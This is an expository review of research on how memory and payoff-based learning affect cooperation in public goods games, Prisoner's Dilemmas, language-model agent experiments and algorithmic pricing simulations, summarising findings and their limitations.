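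Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015), in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, compared rules that might explain individual decisions in three versions of a public goods game. Under the payoff-based rule, as PsyPost describes it, players continue what they were doing if their earnings rise and reverse direction if their earnings fall. This rule helped explain decisions in all three versions. A rule in which players judge success by how much their groupmates earn didn't help explain decisions in any of them. Players did respond to their groupmates' contributions in the standard version, but not in the enhanced version, which also showed them their groupmates' payoffs. Anyone who understands the game can work out these payoffs from the contributions, so showing them shouldn't have removed a real preference for reciprocating.

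In *Learning in a black box*, Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016) looked more closely at how the same participants searched for a better contribution. These are the results for those who played the black box first.

| Behaviour in the next round | After a fall in payoff | After a steady or rising payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the same contribution | 23% | 33% |
| Average change, if they changed it | 11.4 coins | 9.2 coins |
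| Returned to the earlier contribution after trying another | 21% | 8% |

The participants behaved somewhat like learners whose aspiration level is their previous payoff. All of these differences also appeared in the open versions overall. But Nax and colleagues tested only responses to the latest change in payoff, so the results don't show how strongly older payoffs still influenced the participants' choices.

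### How much of the payoff a player controls

Burton-Chellew and West's 2021 study tests the two accounts by asking where contributions should fall fastest. Let N be the group size and m the amount each contributed unit returns to every player. Contributing everything costs a player 1 − m of their money, while the others' contributions can raise the player's payoff by up to m(N − 1). The player's influence over their own payoff is

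i = (1 − m)/[(1 − m) + m(N − 1)].

In the four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6, a player's influence on their own payoff is 0.6/(0.6 + 1.2), or one third. Larger groups and higher returns reduce this influence. If players learn from their payoffs, contributions should fall more slowly when influence is low, because their groupmates' choices make the cost of contributing harder to notice. If players only want to avoid contributing more than others, group size and return shouldn't affect the rate of decline.

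The first step was a new black-box experiment with 216 people, 72 in each of three conditions. With three players and a return of 0.4, influence was 43%, and contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. With 12 players or a return of 0.8, influence was 11–12%, and contributions ended slightly above 50%. Afterwards, at most five participants described the experiment in terms that suggested a social game.

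The 237 published games came from 129 studies with 17,940 participants, in groups of 2 to 100. Contributions again fell faster where players had more influence. The coefficient was −0.44 (95% confidence interval −0.58 to −0.31), after controls for game length, changes in group membership and the information players received. It is probably on a standardised scale, because otherwise raising influence from 11% to 43% would speed up the decline by only 0.14 points per round, compared with about 2.3 in the black box.

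Conditional cooperators might also be more patient when contributions bring larger benefits, which would slow the decline at high returns. Burton-Chellew and West tested several versions of this idea, and none fitted the data nearly as well as influence did. They also tried 14 regressions using group size, return and round, and none fitted better. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* found that in single-round games, where nobody can learn from payoffs, raising the return from 0.4 to 0.8 did not significantly change contributions, which is another reason to doubt the idea.

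Two further results are hard to explain without learning. In 27 of the games, players saw what each groupmate contributed and earned, and influence had no significant effect on the decline in contributions. These players could see in a single round that those who contributed less earned more, so they didn't need to discover it from their own payoffs. In ten other games, with 255 participants, the return was above 1, so contributing everything was best for both the player and the group. Contributions still started at only about 66%, and they rose faster when players had more influence.

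In 2022, Burton-Chellew and West repeated the black-box conditions with 222 people whose groupmates were computers that contributed random amounts. Some participants played 40 rounds instead of 16. The fourth column below is a calculation of how often a player who contributes 5 fewer coins than in the previous round would earn more than in that round, given that the computers' contributions also change.

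| Group size | Return | Influence | Chance of earning more | Final input, 16 rounds | Final input, 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | 73% | 4.7 of 20 coins | not tested |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | 60% | 9.7 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | 55% | 9.4 | 6.2 |

In the two harder conditions, the average player seemed to have learned nothing after 16 rounds, but contributions were much lower after 40. Contributions can therefore look stable in a short game because players are learning slowly.

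By the same calculation, a player who averaged eight payoffs for each of the two inputs would rank them correctly about 96%, 77% and 61% of the time in the three conditions. A longer reward memory should therefore make people stop contributing sooner, as it does for artificial learners without move memory. None of these experiments varied how many past payoffs people could use, so they don't test this prediction.

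### The case for conditional cooperation

The black box removes the social side of the game, so critics can object that people behave differently when they know they have groupmates. To address this, Burton-Chellew and Guérin kept the ordinary game and its instructions and changed only the feedback. Their 616 participants played nine rounds in 154 fixed groups of four.

| Information after each round | Groups | Decline in contributions per round |
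|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | about 1.0 points |
| Groupmates' contributions | 53 | 1.9 points |
| Own payoff | 40 | 3.6 points |
| Both | 40 | about 3.4 points |

Showing players payoffs as well as contributions sped up the decline in contributions by 1.5 points per round, although players could have calculated those payoffs themselves. This is strong evidence that people learn something about the game from seeing payoffs. Seeing groupmates' contributions, compared with seeing no information, sped up the decline by 0.9 points per round. This difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval extends to about 2.2 points, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial effect. Contributions also fell among players who saw neither payoffs nor contributions, perhaps because they had time to think and reread the instructions.

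Before the main game, participants played one round with computers that contributed at random, knowing that no other participant would benefit. Even so, 82% contributed something, and the average contribution was 41%. Afterwards, only 25% correctly answered that the most profitable contribution in a single round doesn't depend on what the others contribute. When asked about their motives, 54% said they wanted to make as much money as possible, and 28% said they wanted to avoid unequal outcomes.

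Defenders of conditional cooperation have tested whether people still contribute after researchers try to remove their confusion. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategies maximise individual income and group income. This had no statistically significant effect on their contributions, their beliefs about others or their willingness to match others' contributions. If people contributed only because they didn't know what paid best, this information should have reduced their contributions.

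In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) required participants to answer questions about the game correctly before playing. These participants contributed significantly more when playing with people than with computers, and only 2.5–4% then failed a test on how to maximise their own income. Wang and colleagues attribute the contributions made when playing with computers mainly to social norms.

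How many people count as confused depends heavily on the question they are asked. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of participants in the second of Wang and colleagues' experiments answered incorrectly when asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what others contribute. The easier test had given them a specific total for the others' contributions and asked for the best reply. Someone could pass it while believing that their own contribution influences what the others do in the same round. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with fewer questions and less feedback, so they can't show that better instruction reduced confusion.

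These experiments leave both accounts open. Players contributed more to people than to computers, which suggests that many care who benefits, but the effect of redundant payoff information suggests that many also misunderstand the game. Learning from payoffs is the better-supported explanation for the decline in contributions, as opposed to their initial level. But the preference for reciprocating may also change during play. *The stability of conditional cooperation* (Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, 2020) found that changing beliefs about others can't fully explain the decline, because people also become less willing to match others' contributions as they gain experience.

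### Showing people a limited record of moves

Experimenters can control how much of the past people can use by making private memories useless and supplying a record of fixed length. Ma, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, with 368 students in 46 groups of eight. In each round, the students played a Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, against a random, anonymous member of their group. Before choosing, they saw what they and this partner had done in their last L meetings, where L ranged from 0 to 4 across groups. They knew that the game would stop at a random round between 150 and 200.

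The record in Ma and colleagues' experiment listed past choices, which means they varied memory of moves. They did not change how students weighed their own past payoffs, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about reward memory.

Cooperation started near 50% in every condition and fell at first, then recovered except among students who saw no record. It was highest, at about 60%, when students saw two past meetings. This was significantly higher than with no record or with four meetings, but Ma and colleagues report no significant difference between two meetings and either one or three. The data therefore give stronger support for a benefit from some memory and a decline by four meetings than for an optimum at exactly two.

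Between 70% and 80% of students mostly cooperated with partners who had cooperated in at least half of the displayed meetings and defected against the others. Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects of a longer record. A longer unbroken run of cooperation made students less likely to defect, so cooperative pairs became more stable. But one more defection in the record reduced students' cooperation by more than one more cooperative move increased it.

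This asymmetry matters more in a longer record, which is more likely to contain a defection. If a partner defects by accident in 5% of meetings, a one-meeting record contains a defection 5% of the time, while a four-meeting record contains at least one 19% of the time. Each defection also stays in a longer record for more rounds. Two students met about once every seven rounds, so a four-meeting record included a defection for about 28 rounds.

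Longer records also made students less likely to stop defecting. After a record of only defections, they were significantly more likely to try cooperating if the record covered one meeting than if it covered two or more. Pairs tended to end up with records of all cooperation or all defection, and rarely left either state. Some pairs therefore came close to lock-in even in a population where average cooperation was above 50%.

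Ma and colleagues' mathematical model reproduces the peak, but this is weak support for their explanation because they chose the model's two free parameters to match the overall cooperation rates it was meant to explain. The individual choices are better evidence because they directly show both the asymmetry and the stabilising effect of a good record.

### What carries over to artificial agents

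The influence formula depends only on the payoffs, so it should also indicate how hard a game is for an artificial agent that learns from its own rewards. The experiments are a weaker guide to how quickly such an agent will learn. People in them played between 9 and about 150 rounds, while simulated Q-learners often play millions. Low influence can keep people contributing for 16 rounds but may delay an artificial learner only briefly, so a short test could make such agents look more cooperative than they will be after more rounds.

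Results from short games can reverse in longer ones. *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation* reports an experiment in which some players saw what they could have earned against their partner's last action. These players cooperated more than others during the first 30 rounds, but less from about round 150 until the game ended at round 600. The information made it harder for them to give up a rule that maximised short-run payoffs.

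People also start with expectations. They contribute about half of their money before receiving any payoff, whereas a Q-learner's first moves depend on the initial estimates its designer chose. People can also change their behaviour without new rewards. When experimenters announce an unexpected restart of a public goods game, contributions often recover. The University of Trento's *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas* attributes this to self-interest combined with mistaken beliefs about the payoffs. The announcement would not change a simple Q-learner's estimates, so the learner would continue to defect. Language models can respond to the announcement, so they may resemble people more closely in this respect.

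The record length that worked best in Ma and colleagues' experiment is unlikely to be the best length for artificial agents, because it depends on how strongly people react to a defection and each student had only seven possible partners. An artificial agent also need not treat good and bad memories differently, as people do. If it does, a longer record of moves could make it slower to forgive, even if it judges its past rewards accurately.

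## Experiments with language model agents given longer histories

A language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay fixed during a game, so it can "learn" about its partner only from the record of past rounds in its prompt. With a history length (HL) of 2, the prompt contains nothing about a round played three rounds ago, whereas a Q-learner's estimates keep a faint trace of every payoff. With an HL of 80, the prompt shows the oldest round in the record as clearly as the newest. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, each line of the record showed the players' moves and the resulting payoffs, so a higher HL extended the model's memory of both.

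### Seven models and four games

Liu and colleagues tested seven open-weight models at nine history lengths from 0 to 80. Each model played against copies of itself for up to 500 rounds, with three runs per setting. In the prompt, the researchers told the agents that the chance of another round was 99% and asked them to maximise their long-run total payoff. The agents had to write out their reasoning before choosing.

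Two of the games were a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0, and a public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5. In the third, the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the lower claimant gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. A player who claims 4 against a claim of 5 therefore gets 6 instead of 5. Only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation.

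In the Trust Game, two cooperators get 10 each and two defectors get 4 each. According to the study, the first player gets 20 for exploiting the second and 2 for being exploited, so defecting always gives it a higher payoff in a single round. The second player gets 6 for exploiting the first and 0 for being exploited, so it does best by matching the first player's move.

Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. These are some of the average cooperation rates.

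| Model and game | HL = 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47% | 99% | 92% | 36% | 17% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3% | 83% | 93% | 99% | 15% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Trust Game | 0% | 100% | 51% | 47% | 46% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A short history usually increased cooperation a lot, since agents can't reciprocate without any. Showing agents more than a few rounds often reduced it. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in students, who cooperated most when they saw two past meetings. Llama-3.3-70B, however, contributed in practically every round of the public goods game at any history length from 1 to 80. Its cooperation collapsed with long histories in the Trust Game, so a model's resistance to long histories can depend on the game.

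Between HL = 2 and HL = 80, cooperation fell by at least 21 points in 15 of the 18 settings where it declined. In the other three, all with Mistral-7B, it fell by 12, 9 and 3 points. Five of the ten stable settings were in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in these the agents cooperated in almost every round once they could see at least one previous round. Because their histories contained almost no defections, these settings provide little evidence of how the models would react to a long history with many defections.

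Individual runs can also differ widely from the average. In the Traveler's Dilemma at HL = 40, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. Three runs would produce about these figures if one pair of agents cooperated almost throughout and the other two pairs almost never did.

As in the experiment with students, a longer record shows each defection for more rounds, which makes such lock-in more likely. If a partner defects by accident in 1% of rounds, a two-round record contains at least one defection 2% of the time, and an 80-round record 55% of the time. Any retaliation then also enters the record.

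Liu and colleagues also offer a psychological explanation, that accumulated defections draw a model's reasoning towards the past and away from the future benefits of cooperating. To test this, they counted words in the agents' written reasoning. At HL = 80, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the counted terms in the stable settings and 34% in the declining ones. But their list of forward-looking terms includes phrases about maintaining and continuing cooperation, which agents that are already cooperating would use whatever their reason for cooperating.

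Another, simpler explanation is that defecting is a sensible reply to a partner that has defected in most of the last 80 rounds, because that partner will probably defect again. To show that long histories distort a model's judgement, an experiment has to show that the model defects more than the evidence justifies.

### Agents with different history lengths

When Liu and colleagues paired an agent that saw 2 rounds of history with one that saw 80 in the Trust Game, the agent with the longer history cooperated less. The gap ranged from 10 to 28 percentage points across five models. For Llama-4-Scout-17B, the agent with the short history cooperated 32% of the time and its partner 4%. In Lipowski's model, the player with the shorter memory cooperated less, but a formula fixed how players responded to past cooperation.

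The agent with the short history was always the first player, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of memory from the effect of role. With the listed payoffs, the second player gains by cooperating in a single round only if the first player cooperates more than half the time. In these pairs, the first player cooperated between 22% and 41% of the time, so defecting was the second player's better choice in the short term, though both would have earned more from lasting cooperation. Swapping the roles would show how much of the gap comes from memory.

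In the public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B contributed 47% of the time when all three agents saw 2 rounds of history, 28% when one agent saw 80, and 16% when two did. In that last group, the agent with the short history contributed 38% of the time and the other two 5%. Llama-4-Scout-17B didn't follow this pattern. Its mixed groups contributed about 90% of the time, compared with 83% when every agent had a short history and 46% when every agent had a long one.

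These comparisons also show how imprecise results from three runs can be. For three GPT-OSS-20B agents that all saw 80 rounds, the average contribution rate is 5% in the main results but 21% in the comparison with mixed groups.

### Replacing the record

Liu and colleagues next kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced the older rounds with invented ones of mutual cooperation. The table shows cooperation in the Trust Game, and its last row gives the results for a real two-round history.

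| Rounds shown | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-4-Scout-17B | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 real | 7% | 10% | 2% | 35% | 3% |
| 40 invented, 40 real | 32% | 11% | 12% | 29% | 13% |
| 60 invented, 20 real | 54% | 25% | 46% | 30% | 18% |
| 78 invented, 2 real | 97% | 84% | 88% | 45% | 36% |
| 2 real | 51% | 51% | 45% | 38% | 29% |

The prompts in the first four rows were equally long, so length alone can't explain the collapse. A long record of cooperation even led to more cooperation than a short real one. This is strong evidence that the content of the record matters.

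Even an agent that weighed its evidence perfectly would cooperate more after reading 78 rounds of cooperation, because they are a good reason to expect cooperation. The increase therefore isn't evidence of a bias. The models also seem to have relied mainly on recent rounds, as a sensible agent would if its partner's behaviour might change. Adding 40 invented cooperative rounds before 40 real ones left Gemma-3-12B at 11%, close to the 12% it reached with only 40 real rounds.

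A second version, in the Traveler's Dilemma, restored some defection to the invented rounds. The moves came from the distribution of actual play, with claims of 3 changed to 2 and claims of 4 changed to 5. With two real rounds at the end, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42% of the time after a purely cooperative record and 3% after the mixed one. But Gemma-3-12B cooperated 94% of the time after the mixed record and 35% after its real history. Changing claims of 4 to 5 makes the record look more cooperative than the actual play, which may explain Gemma-3-12B's result.

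A fixed partner would test bias better. For example, an agent could face a program that defects for 40 rounds and then plays tit-for-tat, starting with cooperation. Researchers could show the agent the last 2, 20 or 80 rounds and measure how much payoff it loses compared with the best reply. If an agent shown 80 rounds keeps defecting after dozens of cooperative moves, it is giving old defections too much weight.

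Tests against partners with fixed strategies would also expose a weakness of invented records. An agent that reads 78 rounds of imaginary cooperation sees nearly the same record even when its partner always defects, so it may be easy to exploit. Pairing two copies of a model that both read such a record can't reveal this weakness.

### Removing the written reasoning

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments but told the models to output only their move. In the Trust Game at HL = 80, Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rate was 100%, compared with 7% when it wrote out its reasoning. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation rate in the Traveler's Dilemma rose from 8% to 85%. These are the most extreme cases, because the researchers chose the game in which reasoning lowered each model's cooperation the most.

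In other cases, reasoning increased cooperation. In the public goods game with a history length of 80, Gemma-3-12B contributed 53% of the time with written reasoning and never without it. Without reasoning, several models chose the same move, either cooperation or defection, at almost every history length. They may have stopped responding to the record, which protects cooperation only if their usual move is to cooperate.

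The two GPT-OSS models cooperated less with longer histories even when instructed not to explain their answers. Between HL = 2 and HL = 80, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 97% to 25% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 91% to 2% in the Trust Game. OpenAI trained both models to reason before answering, so the instruction may not have stopped them from reasoning.

The no-reasoning results at HL = 3 also look wrong. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 61% of the time in the Trust Game at HL = 3, but 100% of the time at every other history length above 0. Gemma-3-12B contributed 79% of the time in the public goods game at HL = 3 and never at any other length. Both figures are much closer to the results with reasoning (51% and 71%, respectively), so the models may have reasoned in those runs.

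### Training a model to look ahead

To test whether forward-looking reasoning causes cooperation, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B (trained it further) on selected examples of reasoning. They collected reasoning from six models in the public goods game and had another model score how forward-looking each text was. After further filtering, 1,751 texts remained. The researchers never selected texts by the move each one ended with.

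| Cooperation at HL = 80 | Original Mistral-7B | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 50% | 100% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85% | 100% |
| Trust Game | 35% | 100% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 17% | 96% |

The model hadn't simply learned to repeat a label. Contributing was option A0 in the training texts, but in the Traveler's Dilemma A0 is the lowest claim and A3 is the cooperative one. Performance on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding hardly changed.

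98% of the forward-looking training texts ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate in general without learning to look ahead. Two agents that always cooperate never see a defection, so a longer history gives them no reason to stop. Training another copy on equally cooperative texts that don't mention the future would help distinguish the two explanations. Testing the model against an agent that always defects would also help, since a model that thinks ahead should eventually stop cooperating.

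### Reasoning models and free-riding

Models trained to reason at length before answering may cooperate less even when everyone has the same history. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a public goods game with seven agents for 15 rounds. Each agent saw the last five rounds and had 20 tokens per round. It first joined one of two groups, one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other. Agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer counted as free-riders.

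| Model | Average contribution | Share of free-riders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% |

All the reasoning models contributed less on average than the four ordinary models tested. However, o3-mini contributed more as the amount of reasoning increased, although its high-effort result and the o1-preview result each come from a single run. The models also chose different groups, which complicates the comparison. Llama-3.3-70B almost always joined the group with rewards and punishments, while o1-mini did so only 28% of the time, and contributing is more attractive where others can reward it.

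Changing one model's instructions avoids the problem of comparing differently trained models. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) found that asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 percentage points. This result and those from Liu's team suggest that reasoning can cause defection, but the direction and size of the effect depend on the model and the game.

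### Training on a shared reward

Training changes a model's weights, so it can alter how the model plays even if the history in the prompt stays the same. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents. The agents were all copies of the model, and each received the same credit for the team's total reward. At several points, the researchers tested the model on games it had not been trained on.

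In a public goods game, average contributions were about 50% of the endowment at training step 50, 81% at step 100 and 31% at step 150. They recovered to 50–53% by steps 186–200. From step 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the final round in 71% of runs, compared with 23% at step 100. When agents could punish each other, average contributions stayed at 94–97% throughout training.

The model also became more cautious in a Stag Hunt with eight players. Hunting the stag succeeds only if at least six agents take part, while hunting a hare guarantees 4 tokens. The share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%. In their reasoning, agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but not self-interest. In one example, only four agents chose the stag in the first round, and others cited this failure as a reason to choose the hare in the second.

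Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation became more conditional, persisting where others enforced it or where it benefited the agent within the game. The shared reward may have contributed, because an agent that hurts its team during training also lowers its own reward. The agents therefore had no incentive to free-ride and little reason to learn how to deal with free-riders. But the researchers didn't train a comparable model on individual rewards, so the same changes might have occurred without a shared reward. They also didn't vary how long the effects of past rewards lasted in training, so their results don't show what a longer reward memory would do.

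### Larger groups and newer models

Longer histories also reduced cooperation in a much larger group. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) simulated 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents moved around a plane and played a Prisoner's Dilemma with anyone nearby. Each agent saw its neighbours' current moves and a record of up to three past interactions with each neighbour. In the main version, the researchers also gave every agent scores for five personality traits, such as agreeableness.

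| Past interactions shown per neighbour | Cooperation with assigned personalities | Cooperation without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

Remembering even one interaction reduced cooperation here but usually increased it in Liu's experiments. One likely reason is that these agents could respond to their neighbours' current moves without a record, so a record helped them less. Half of the agents also started as defectors, and a random 3% of moves flipped at each step, so the first records contained many defections. Agents with longer records continued to see those defections for longer.

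Hishiki and colleagues also used a program to rate the emotional tone of sentences in the agents' remarks about the past. The remarks became more negative as the records grew, even in the first 30 steps. The researchers take this as a sign that the model interprets longer memories more negatively. But longer records also gave the agents more defections to mention, so the tone may simply reflect what had happened.

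Some newer models hardly respond to the record of past rounds. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B. Six agents each started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 of them in each of ten rounds. They could see the full history. If the group contributed less than 120 units in total, everyone lost their remaining units with probability p.

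Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share of the target at every positive value of p. Four also contributed when p was 0 and contributing could only cost them money. Every model still contributed something when its five partners were programs that never contributed, which put the target out of reach. Yet when asked separately, several models correctly identified which choice paid more on average.

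Agents like these might keep cooperating no matter how long the history is, but only because they ignore their partners, which also makes them easy to exploit. Huynh and colleagues chose models that companies might use to run many agents, not the strongest available, and didn't vary the history length. Their results therefore don't show whether the strongest models cooperate less when they see more rounds.

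Results from one model also don't reliably predict how others will behave. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates ranging from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Models from the same company tended to behave alike.

Bin Tareaf compared open models with people in the four-player public goods game in which each contributed unit returns 0.4. The agents played ten rounds and in each round saw the previous five. Of the eleven models with complete results, seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three didn't change, and only one showed the decline typical of people. A simulated conditional cooperator's contributions fell from 48% to 7%, while a simulated payoff-based learner's fell by only 3 points. People's behaviour in these games is therefore a weak basis for predicting how language models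 will use their records.

Minor details of the prompt can matter as much as memory. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in the prompt, one model's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell by 58 points. Liu's team always listed cooperation first in three of their four games. A fixed order can't by itself explain why cooperation changes with HL, but it may have affected how cooperative the models were to begin with.

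### Shorter, summarised and selective records

The simplest way to edit a history is to shorten it. Cutting it from 80 rounds to 2 raised GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 21% to 92%. Liu and colleagues suggest selective forgetting and summaries as alternatives, but leave both for future research. Bin Tareaf tested several changes that gave the agents no new information, including adding summary statistics to the full record. Across all of these changes, only 8 of 71 comparisons showed a significant effect. But agents given the added summary could still see all the old defections, so this doesn't show what would happen if a summary replaced the record.

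Summarizing a long history as a total could hide important changes in a partner's behavior. "Your partner cooperated in 40 of the last 80 rounds" fits both a partner who defected for 40 rounds and then switched to cooperating, and one who did the reverse. An agent that sees only the total can't forgive the first partner without also trusting the second. Including the last few rounds with the total would let the agent tell them apart.

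Summaries could also separate the two kinds of memory that these experiments lengthen together. Researchers could show models the moves from the last 2 or 80 rounds and the average payoff from each action over the last 2 or 80 rounds, choosing the two lengths independently. The payoffs would need to be averaged because each payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma reveals the other player's move. If cooperation fell only when the list of moves grew, the memory of individual defections would be responsible. If it fell only when the averaging period grew, the models would be reacting to a longer memory of payoffs.

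## Pricing algorithms in simulations and in real markets

Sellers of similar products face a social dilemma. They all earn more if prices stay high, but each can gain by undercutting the others. Economists call cooperation between sellers collusion. It makes buyers pay higher prices, so a regulator usually wants pricing algorithms to defect.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates such a market. In its main version, two sellers each have a cost of 1 per unit. The competitive price, which is the equilibrium of a single round, is about 1.47, and the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit is about 1.92. If the sellers could choose only between these two prices, the paper's demand formula would give the following profits per round, multiplied by 100.

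| Profit to a seller who charges... | if the rival charges 1.92 | if the rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.92 | 33.7 | 11.8 |
| 1.47 | 36.8 | 22.3 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging 1.92 counts as cooperating. When both sellers cooperate, the share of potential buyers who buy anything falls from 94% to 73%, and those who still buy pay more.

### Sellers that see the last round's prices

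Calvano and colleagues simulated sellers as Q-learners that each chose among 15 prices. Each seller's state was the pair of prices from the last round, so it had one round of move memory and 225 possible states. The discount factor γ was 0.95, and exploration faded out during the run. They measured profits on a scale from 0% (competitive) to 100% (the joint maximum).

Across a wide range of learning rates and exploration schedules, average profit gains were between 70% and 90%. Gains tended to be largest when the learning rate α was low and the sellers explored extensively, but lowering α too far reduced them. A long reward memory therefore helped sellers collude, up to a point. Sellers without move memory gained little more than the coarse price grid alone would produce. Gains also depended on foresight, and were only 16% at a discount factor of γ = 0.35.

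The researchers forced one seller to cut its price for one round after training, to find out why the sellers didn't undercut each other. The rival cut its own price in the next round, and both then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. For example, a rival with a starting price of 1.78 dropped to about 1.54. The forced price cut lowered the first seller's long-run profit in more than 95% of cases.

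Profit gains averaged 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. Part of this decline comes from the experiment's design, because each seller had over 750,000 estimates to learn in the four-seller market, compared with 3,375 in the two-seller market, but no more time to explore. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers explore more and lowered their learning rate, the gain rose to about 75%.

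### Whether punishment keeps prices high

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market and then stopped them from learning. A one-round price cut was again unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But in 960 pairs, the rival also cut its price after a seller raised its own. This doesn't rule out punishment, because a strategy that reacts to every price change can still deter cuts.

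In a second, more damaging test, they calculated each seller's best plan against its rival's fixed strategy, allowing for plans that keep undercutting for many rounds. Sellers could have earned 17.5% more on average by following these plans. Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half of their pairs were in equilibrium and that sellers lost only 0.2% on average by not playing the best reply. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference mainly to the earlier test, which they think checked only one price change at a time. The difference in training explains some of it, since the possible gain fell to 10.4% in five pairs trained until their strategies were stable, as Calvano's were.

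If this is right, punishment deters brief price cuts, but prices also stay high because the sellers never try the longer deviations that would be profitable. Failing to try alternatives can trap learners in defection, but here it would help keep them cooperating.

### High prices without memory of moves

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) showed how Q-learners can keep prices high even if they can't remember prices. In one example, two sellers with no costs can each charge 2 or 0.5. Each earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. If they choose different prices, the cheaper seller earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing.

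Suppose that α = 0.1 and γ = 0, and that both sellers charge 2 and value that price at 1.

1. Each seller occasionally tries 0.5 and earns 1.25, so its estimate for 0.5 gradually rises. Seller A's estimate reaches 1.01 while seller B's is 0.95.
2. A starts undercutting. B earns nothing at 2, so its estimate for 2 drops to 0.90. This is below its estimate for 0.5, and B cuts its price as well.
3. Both now earn 0.625 in most rounds. Their estimates for 0.5 fall quickly because they update them almost every round. Their estimates for 2 fall only when one of them returns to that price alone and earns nothing.
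4. After 13 rounds without further exploration, both sellers value 2 at 0.81 and 0.5 at slightly less. They return to 2 in the same round, earn 1 each, and their estimates for 2 start to recover.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling". The sellers explore independently, but their payoffs depend on the same pair of prices, so their estimates tend to move together. They often switch prices at nearly the same time, so they don't learn how badly a high price does against a low one. A price war looks like punishment, although neither seller is responding to what the other did.

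The mechanism depends on uneven memory of rewards, because a seller updates only its estimate for the price it charges. During a price war, its estimate for the low price soon stops reflecting the earlier profits from undercutting, while its estimate for the high price still reflects past profits. If the seller also worked out what the other price would have earned and updated both estimates every round, its estimate for the high price would soon fall and the sellers would compete. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that learners who update all actions equally fast learn to play a dominant strategy if there is one. Updating every estimate requires a seller to know more than its own payoffs.

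More exploration also helps prevent this kind of cooperation, but the exploration rate may have to be very high. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3.8, 3.6, 2 and 1.8, their formula requires a rate of about 67% to rule it out.

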